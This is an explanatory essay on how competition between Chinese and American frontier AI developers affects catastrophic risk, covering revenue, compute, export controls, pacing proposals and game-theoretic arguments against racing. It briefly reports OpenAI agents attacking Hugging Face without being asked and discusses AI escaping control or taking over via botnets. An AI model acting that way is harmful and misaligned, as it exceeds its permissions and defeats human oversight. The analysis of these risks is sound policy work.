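# Competition between Chinese and Western frontier AI models and its effect on safety

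## The competitors and the question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2024, only American companies built such models. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, released R1, which came close to the best American systems, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans since. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on global problems, estimates the gap at about six and a half months.

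People who study AI risk disagree about how the closeness of this competition affects the chance of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Some want a large American lead, because a developer that is far ahead has time to be careful. Others think the rush itself is the danger, and a third group thinks the world is safer with several comparable powers than with one. All three groups rely on claims about who is competing with whom, and over what.

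### The developers

Five American companies matter most. OpenAI set off the present boom with ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021 after its founders left OpenAI because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). Google builds its Gemini models at Google DeepMind. Meta became known in the field for its Llama models, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, is now part of SpaceX. The writer Mehran Gul regards the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), he counts dozens of companies in China with competitive models.

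The Chinese companies have odder origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad and makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi. Veterans of the AI company SenseTime started MiniMax, which gets most of its revenue from outside China. The other three companies have large businesses outside AI. Alibaba, the online retailer, publishes Qwen. Outside developers have built more than 100,000 derivatives of it, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users. Xiaomi, the phone maker, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within twelve months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy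 access to models.

Europe's main competitor is Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 that publishes the weights of many of its models. It is much smaller than the leading American companies, and the dispute about safety is mostly about the United States and China.

### Money, staff, compute and openness

China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to an October 2026 report in *Leading AI companies* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a Chinese summary of the report by 张, shows Anthropic's revenue running at about $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. ByteDance earns about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion and Zhipu $1.8 billion, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax each earn about $1 billion or less. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures leave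 out part of their AI business, so the true percentage is probably somewhat higher.

Fund-raising shows the same imbalance. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek raises $15 billion to challenge Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek's latest round brought in about $15 billion, one of the largest ever in China. Anthropic raised about $105 billion in November 2026 alone. Its stock-market listing brought in some $79 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private sale of shares to large companies such as Google and Nvidia brought in $26 billion. Investment in buildings and chips is less lopsided. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than double the year before, against about $800 billion for American data centres, according to a Chinese press account,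 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

Staff numbers are harder to find. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate that around 2,800 Anthropic employees could hold at least $1 million each in vested shares, which gives a rough minimum for the company's size. Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* gives nearly 1,000 employees for Zhipu, but that story dates from when Zhipu's chatbot brought in little more than 10 million yuan a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable and should carry little weight. Headcount also doesn't measure talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours notes that more and more of them stay there to work.

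Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that, on this measure, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. These figures count compute by owner, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's supply, at least about twice what all Chinese companies together owned. Chinese firms also rent compute in data centres abroad. The 5% figure excludes this and smuggled chips, so it understates what they can use, though Epoch AI doubts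 that smuggling comes anywhere near closing the gap.

The effect is visible in the largest training runs of 2025. According to Luong, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than thirty times the roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ used for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools used to make them, account for part of the shortage. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) traces these controls to October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

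Chinese companies lead in openness. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. They may still keep the training data and code private, and most "open" models are open only in this narrower sense. Four of the five best open-weight models come from China, according to an August review by BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The leading American models are closed, so customers can use them through a service but can't download them.

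Releasing a model's weights attracts users but loses the developer revenue. When Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter and published its weights in late August 2026, twelve other companies were selling access to the model a day later. Within twenty days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, by 张's account. Moonshot has already acted to limit this kind of loss. Its licence for Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July, requires any company that sells access to models and earns over $20 million a year to sign a commercial agreement first. The openness of Chinese models is therefore a business decision that their developers can reverse.

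Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer asks the stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers legitimately do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it made smaller, cheaper models from R1. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is over distilling a rival's model without the rival's consent.

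### Three routes to catastrophe

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the dangers he saw in powerful AI included misuse by individuals and nation-states and the loss of control of AI systems, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Either could be catastrophic. War between states could also be catastrophic, and it deserves separate treatment because it can happen even when every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

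Misuse includes a small group designing a pathogen with a model's help and a government using AI against its own population. Rivalry affects how many parties hold a dangerous capability and how soon they get it. A developer with no close rival can offer a worrying model only through a service that refuses some requests and records the rest. Once a comparable model is released with open weights, users can train away its refusals and the developer cannot recall the copies. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns and says that China is expected to match it within months. The narrower that gap, the less time defenders have to fix their software. However, open models also reach defenders whom an American company might never have served.

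Rivalry could lead to war through fear, because a government that expects its rival's AI to bring a decisive military advantage has a reason to act first, by sabotage or by force. It is much less clear how the size of the gap between rivals affects this risk. Rivals that are nearly equal might deter each other, but each might also believe that a little more effort would win. A wide lead could settle the contest without conflict, or it could frighten the weaker side into striking while it still can. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a multipolar world, in which several states or companies hold comparable frontier AI and none can dictate to the rest, is stable.

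Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct or stop it. Competition affects this risk mainly by reducing the time available for safety work. Safety testing takes weeks, and finding out why a model misbehaves can take far longer. A developer with a competitor close behind loses some of its lead during that time. A developer is racing if it develops AI faster than it would choose to without rivals. Speed alone does not prove racing, since a monopolist might also hurry, for revenue or for the cures it hopes AI will find. Evidence of racing is hard to interpret because it requires an argument about what a company would have done without rivals.

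Pacing, the opposite policy, means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can catch up. In the same remarks, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted by Hindustan Times. The promise doesn't specify a capability or test that would trigger a delay, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company keeps it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September, was unpersuaded and spent that day at a protest outside its headquarters calling for a ban on self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

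Whether one side makes AI safer by slowing down depends on which rival is behind it. If the rival is less careful, a pause may let it take the lead, and the system that escapes control will then be the rival's. If the rival is at least as careful, this objection to pausing is much weaker. A measure can also lower one risk while raising another. Cutting off a rival's access to chips, for example, may delay misuse and loss of control but also give the rival's government a grievance and a motive for sabotage.

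### Three races under one name

"The AI race" can refer to any of three contests, and an argument that holds for one often fails for the others.

AI companies also compete with others in their own country. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.75 trillion, while OpenAI had just raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had sought, as The News' *OpenAI gets massive funding* reports. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion on computing, with about $70 billion due within twelve months, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Those commitments would give it good reason to release products quickly even if there were no Chinese developers. Competition within China may be even more intense. More than ten developers are cutting prices against each other, and Zhipu's shares have fallen 81% since a peak in June,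 according to Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*. Gul thinks Chinese companies compete as fiercely with one another as with anyone overseas.

Chinese and American companies compete for customers as well as capability. Fortune (2026) reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese at one point in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices to reduce the Chinese cost advantage. But OpenRouter probably attracts developers looking for low prices, and the revenue figures show that most of the money still goes to American companies. The two groups may also have different goals. A June commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that China is trying to put AI to industrial use, not to win the frontier race. Luong leaves open whether Chinese companies prefer this or do it because they cannot get enough chips. This matters for safety because,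 if chips are the constraint, a larger supply would bring Chinese developers back into a contest for the frontier.

Governments compete for security and power. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that with the United States only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts". Beijing's AI+ programme of August 2025 has a different goal, setting targets for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. The two governments have also begun to talk to each other about AI.

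State money makes it hard to separate this contest from the commercial ones. Rhodium estimates that state funds and related bodies supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. But companies and governments do not always want the same things. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen the limits on Nvidia's sales abroad despite his concern about months.

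The distinction matters when someone cites China as the reason for not slowing down, which is a claim about competition between the two countries' governments or companies. If the pressure to release a particular model came from another American company, the collapse of China's AI industry would not have relieved it, and neither would a treaty that left American companies free to race one another. Conversely, an agreement among American companies to limit their pace would not restrain Chinese developers.

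American companies would still compete with each other if no Chinese developer were near the frontier. The effect of Chinese competition is therefore the difference between the present, with Chinese models a few months behind, and a world in which they trail by years. The question is whether a close Chinese rival makes catastrophe more or less likely, and how.

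## The case for keeping a large American lead

Some people argue that the United States should widen its lead because a close Chinese rival makes catastrophe more likely. They mostly agree on the means, above all export controls, but they want the lead for different reasons. Some want time to make AI safe and are willing to give up part of the lead to get it. Others, including President Trump, treat the lead as the goal and safety rules as a handicap.

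### A lead as time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then make perhaps a decade's progress in a year or less. He thought that year would be especially dangerous because each new system would be far more capable than the last one anybody had studied. A country two years ahead could stop partway and spend some months on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, but a country two months ahead would not have time to do so. Aschenbrenner also thought that a clear American lead would persuade China to negotiate, since its leaders would know they couldn't win. Better security at American companies was one of his main demands, because the theft of a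 model could eliminate the lead at once.

Two years later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He writes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could now greatly reduce the risk.

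China sets the limit on how far he would slow down. His argument has four steps:

1. Safety work needs more time than the present pace allows.
2. American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.
3. A Chinese lead would be a grave danger in itself.
4. Democracies should therefore make their lead "as large as possible", which gives them more time to use.

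NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei wants governments to widen the lead by keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on smuggling and stopping unauthorised distillation. IFP, an American think tank, recommends largely the same measures, plus tighter controls on chipmaking tools. It hopes to gain "time and leverage" to manage the risks of automated AI research.

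*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are compatible. If export controls slow Chinese developers by more than pacing slows American ones, both sides slow down and the gap still grows. Amodei also wants China's cooperation, in four stages from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, and this is harder to reconcile with a large lead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that safety talks with China go best when America is far ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, a large lead helps in negotiations only when the United States is prepared to give some of it up.

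Anthropic also argues that a lead reduces competitive pressure. When Chinese models are level or close behind, companies in both countries feel more pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. But the American lead is shared by several competing companies. If Anthropic alone stopped developing models for three months, the lead over China would hardly change, and OpenAI would pull ahead of Anthropic. No company can use the national lead to slow down on its own, so Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with governments' help where competition law forbids such agreements.

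### What a three-month pause costs

Suppose the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best American one, and both sides normally advance at the same speed. American developers then stop all work on new capabilities for three months. If Chinese developers keep their pace, the American lead shrinks to four months. If they stop too, the lead stays at seven months, though the pause still delays whatever good the next models would have done.

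Chinese developers might also slow to a fraction *s* of their normal pace without stopping. An American pause of *p* months would then cut a seven-month lead to 7 − *s* × *p* months, and Chinese developers would catch up after 7 ÷ *s* months.

| Chinese pace during the pause | Lead after three months | Longest pause before China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half | 5.5 months | 14 months |
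| Stopped | 7 months | No limit |

The loss would take a while to appear in published estimates, because researchers measure the gap by comparing when each side reached the same level. Seven months after the pause began, Chinese developers working at full pace would reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, so the measured gap would still be seven months. It would fall to four months only with later models. Until then, a government that relied on the published figure could think the pause had not shortened its lead.

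Amodei proposes slowing progress rather than halting it, but each extra month for safety work would still use up a month of the lead. If the Americans work at half speed while the Chinese continue at full speed, a seven-month lead lasts fourteen months. In that time the Americans make seven months' progress, so they gain seven extra months for safety work.

Seven months is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Anthropic's *2028* says that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would cover the time he wants, but if China continued at full pace, a slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead and end in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic wants to avoid. The lead would have to be longer than the slowdown, or China would have to slow down as well.

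The worst case may be too pessimistic. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from the same seven-month gap but adds about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house before release. It also concludes that Chinese developers would slow somewhat if American developers did, because they learn so much from American models. On those assumptions, a three-month American pause would leave the US more than six months ahead.

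Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the calculation fails for a different reason. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead the United States has. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international deal. If China refuses and is determined to race, he thinks the United States should go as slowly as it can without losing while it tries to slow China down. This fallback is close to Amodei's position, and the two differ mainly on how long safety work will take and whether to try for a deal first.

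### Why Chinese primacy in particular

Step three of Amodei's argument needs its own defence, because an American system that escaped control would be just as catastrophic as a Chinese one. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. Amodei writes that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

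The claim about carelessness fits poorly with the rest of the essay. Amodei's main evidence that AI is dangerous now is an accident at OpenAI, and he adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. This part of the argument works only if Chinese developers are less careful than American developers actually are, not just less careful than they should be.

One argument for keeping the lead is that China's government could deliberately use AI for repression. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to cooperate in watching and punishing others, and that AI could remove that limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that Amodei, in an earlier essay, said an autocracy could use against its citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance,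 personalised propaganda over many years, and AI advisers on strategy. A government with all four might never lose power. Anthropic singles out China because it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled developers close to the frontier, and because its security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control people in Xinjiang.

An American lead would do less to prevent repression than to prevent conquest. A government can control its own population with models that are good enough for the job, even if they aren't the best in the world. If next year's American models could run an automated police state, Chinese models could probably do so a year or two later, even with the lead Anthropic wants. Military power, however, depends on how one side's systems compare with the other's. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview,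 which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the military danger more than he has shown it. An army with a slightly better model still needs minerals, factories, engineers and a way to get its drones to the battlefield. A lead on a general benchmark is weak evidence that an army has any of these. The lead becomes dangerous when it gives one side a specific ability, such as launching a cyberattack that the other can neither detect nor recover from. Mythos is some evidence that this can happen, at least in cyberwarfare, where there is little to manufacture.

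Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey. This is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both a Chinese project that fails to control its system and one that succeeds.

Amodei considers it illegitimate for a democratic government to use AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda on its own people, and he worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. His preference for an American lead therefore depends on courts, legislatures and elections continuing to restrain whoever controls the technology.

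### Speed as the goal

The White House plan "Winning the Race" and Sacks's remark that every month counts come from people who worry much less about losing control of AI. Trump gave the reasoning as "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari's 2026 *AI slow down*). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If the winner gains a lasting advantage over everyone else, the United States can't safely give up any of its lead, and a rule that delays American companies by a month brings the country a month closer to permanent defeat.

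Anthropic provides some of the best support for this view, though it draws a different conclusion. More compute lets a company run more experiments and find more efficient methods, and better models help to build their successors. Because these advantages compound, a month lost now could grow into a much larger gap. But Amodei wants to slow this feedback loop, because it could produce systems faster than people can learn to understand them.

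Trump and Amodei therefore disagree less about China than about the technology. Trump has called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. If he is right, a three-month pause gives up as much as three months of lead for no benefit. But if AI systems might escape control, reaching the most powerful ones first offers no protection against that, and the accident may simply happen in America.

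The administration has pursued a large lead less single-mindedly than its slogans suggest. Trump has kept export controls on the most advanced chips, but he has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, one of the company's better ones, which a government that took "every month counts" literally would not do. 80,000 Hours reports that the sales stalled because Beijing told its companies to hold off. NDTV notes that the administration has also held back from harsher measures against smuggling and from sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. It has a reason to hold back, since Beijing could restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

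The administration is still open to some safety measures. When they met in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an alert system for serious AI incidents, although Trump told reporters there that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By November, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Measures like these cause almost no delay, so they don't show whether the administration would ever accept slower development for safety.

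### Whether anyone would use the lead

People who want to use the lead and people who only want to keep it can support the same export controls for years. Their disagreement starts to matter in practice when someone proposes slowing down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that the lead will ever seem large enough for that. She wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026 that several people in Washington had told her stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies, she writes, the goal is always a larger lead. A country can never reach that goal, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent objection to regulating the speed of AI.

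Qian thinks concern about losing to China comes more from anxiety than from any measurement. The usual indices have shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year, but people who fear losing can always point to something else that China has in abundance, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power is of little use to a developer that cannot get advanced chips. Some people also cite returning scientists, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian argues that neither advantage could change the order of the leading models during a slowdown.

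She bases her claim that nobody has a number on a set of conversations, but a number isn't hard to construct. The lead a country needs is the time that safety work requires, multiplied by the fraction of its pace that the rival keeps up, plus whatever margin the country wants to have left. If the work takes twelve months, China keeps its full pace and the United States wants to finish three months ahead, it needs a lead of fifteen months. If China slows to half its pace, the United States needs nine months, which is about the lead ChinaTalk estimates it already has. People disagree about how long the safety work will take. Amodei speaks of a year or two and Lifland of many years, and if Lifland is right, no plausible lead would be enough.

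Amodei's own proposal partly answers Qian. He wants companies to begin slowing now, with the lead they have, while governments work to enlarge it, so his plan does not depend on first reaching a lead of unstated size. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) goes on to propose legal speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei could still be wrong about the timing.

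A leading developer can also use its position for safety, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Its Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Firefox's developers then fixed almost twenty times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. These are Anthropic's figures, and they don't show how many of the bugs were dangerous. The programme depended on Anthropic's lead, because withholding Mythos would have protected very few people if a Chinese developer had already published the weights of an equally capable model.

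Anthropic gave up sales by delaying Mythos, but not necessarily any of its lead in capability. A company that holds back a finished model can keep training the next one, and ChinaTalk's article argues that long delays before release might even widen the American lead, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from. The Mythos delay is good evidence that a leader will postpone a release when defenders need time, but weaker evidence that it will stop improving its models, which is what Amodei now asks for. American companies' pauses in training in 2026 are better evidence that a leader will stop, though accidents with their own systems prompted some of them.

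Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice because of circumstances. Amodei concedes that a company at the front can pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field by being there. If the same is true of countries, building a lead uses up part of the time it provides.

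## The case against racing

Aschenbrenner and Amodei accept that a contest over powerful AI is dangerous, but think a Chinese victory would be worse. Some academics argue that this comparison misleads both the United States and China, because a race to build the most powerful AI would harm every country in it, including the leader.

The goal of such a race would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would be far better. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that trying to build either first would expose the United States to three dangers: China might win anyway, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether.

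### Three dangers

Rendall and his co-authors write least about the possibility that China wins. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a country can lose its lead if a rival steals its technology. On a five-level scale of security, only the top level would reliably stop a determined and well-funded state, and most experts put AI companies at level two or three. But the possibility of China winning is an odd reason not to race, since a country that holds back is even easier to overtake. The argument works only if American haste makes China hurry too, which these authors believe.

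A race could lead to war in several ways. Armed forces would automate more of their decisions, which would leave people less time to think in a crisis. Each side would find it harder to judge the other's strength, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Both governments might then expect to win, which would make them more likely to fight. Either might also fear that the other was about to gain a permanent lead, and states have started preventive wars over that fear before.

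Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. On their account, the risk of war would be greatest late in a race, which makes it a weaker objection to today's competition.

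Opponents of racing consider loss of control the gravest danger. A race would leave less time for safety work, draw people and money away from it, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept an argument often made by people who favour speed, that safety researchers need powerful models both to study and to help with the work, but they point out that racing leaves less time to use each one. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. Much safety research also consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour, and a bad result is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Laws and international agreements are even harder to speed up than safety research.

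Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a good lead could use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and his colleagues reply that he assumed both that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence and that the US government would care enough about safety to use the lead that way. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

### The Manhattan Trap

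In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the assumptions of people who want to race are correct, racing is self-defeating. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China proposed a similar programme to acquire AGI.

Critics of racing argue that the case for it requires two assumptions. The first is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, one that could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Without a decisive advantage, winning isn't worth the danger, and if China doesn't understand what is at stake, the United States has no rival to beat.

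Now suppose that both assumptions are true and the United States starts a project. China must regard it as a threat to its existence, so it has reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race.
- The United States might keep its progress secret, but the data centres, power use and supply chains would be very hard to hide.
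- China might hold off because it still expected to win, but it would expect that only in a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

A lead long enough for safety work would also end China's hope of catching up, which is one of its reasons not to attack. This is a problem for anyone who wants a large lead in order to be careful.

If the project survives, its builders must still control what they have made. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else. If the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct, losing control is also more likely, because such an advantage probably requires extremely fast progress. If AI improved gradually, rivals could copy it or intervene before anyone got far enough ahead to dominate. Fast progress would leave researchers very little time to replace methods of control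 that stopped working as the systems became more capable.

Even a system that stayed under control could destroy American democracy. Whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or one government agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. A project built quickly and in secret would also have escaped most public scrutiny.

The argument is strong against a crash programme to build superintelligence, but much weaker against seeking better AI for the economy or a modest military advantage. Katzke and Futerman write that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so someone could accept their whole argument and still support export controls on chips. The risk of attack is also less certain than the argument implies. A government that puts survival first would fear American nuclear retaliation, so Katzke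 and Futerman have to suppose that it might expect to keep the fighting limited.

### Two kinds of dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both papers argue that the United States and China are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. The table compares the two dilemmas using scores from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, with higher numbers better for the country making the choice.

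| What the two countries do | Score in a prisoner's dilemma | Score in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. In the trust dilemma, a country whose rival holds back gets 5 by holding back too and 3 by racing, so it does better to hold back. If the rival races, it still does better to race.

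A trust dilemma can still end badly, because if each government expects the other to race, both will, and neither can improve its position by stopping alone. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that this is already happening. It claims that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but that each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the trust dilemma by changing three scores in the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the score for both countries racing from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophic risks. They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because AGI might not let a country dominate a rival that is only slightly behind. After these two changes, racing is still never worse than restraint. Restraint becomes the better response to restraint only when they also raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect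 the benefits of cooperation. Their result therefore depends on cooperation working well, which their opponents doubt. They could have avoided this by lowering the score for racing alone further, since a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI.

On the trust dilemma's scores, the United States does better on average by holding back if it thinks the probability *p* that China will also hold back is more than one third. Holding back is worth 5*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a score of 10 and racing while the other side holds back a score of 2, with the other scores unchanged, which lowers the threshold to one ninth. This is why they think a treaty could work without perfect verification.

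However, neither paper measures these scores, and the threshold depends heavily on the score for being left behind. Both papers set it at 0, one point below a race between both countries. A government that feared conquest might set it at −10, and in the table above it would then have to be about 85% sure that China was holding back. But if it thought a race was almost as bad, at −9, the threshold would return to one third. So the argument depends mainly on whether governments think being left behind would be much worse than a race.

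*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung co-wrote that paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the paper on the triple risk, so their shared conclusion does not come from three independent groups.

### Whether China is racing

If China isn't racing to AGI, an American race might persuade it to start. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, the Cambridge professor Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies frontier AI governance, contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first. In a separate paper, which Rendall and his co-authors quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated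 actors".

His evidence is largely the absence of expected signs. He found no support for the story in China's public rhetoric or in what outsiders can see of its investment and concentration of resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in a real race, governments would spend heavily on the most advanced models, researchers would stop moving between countries, and developers would keep their best models secret. In 2025 they saw little of this on either side.

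The story has also been useful to American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that they began to use competition with China as an argument against regulation, and cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony as an example. Politicians also make this argument. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. But a threat may be real even if companies have a motive to exaggerate it. Transformer also traces American fears to a 2017 Chinese government plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan gave Americans reason to expect competition in AI, though not necessarily a race to AGI.

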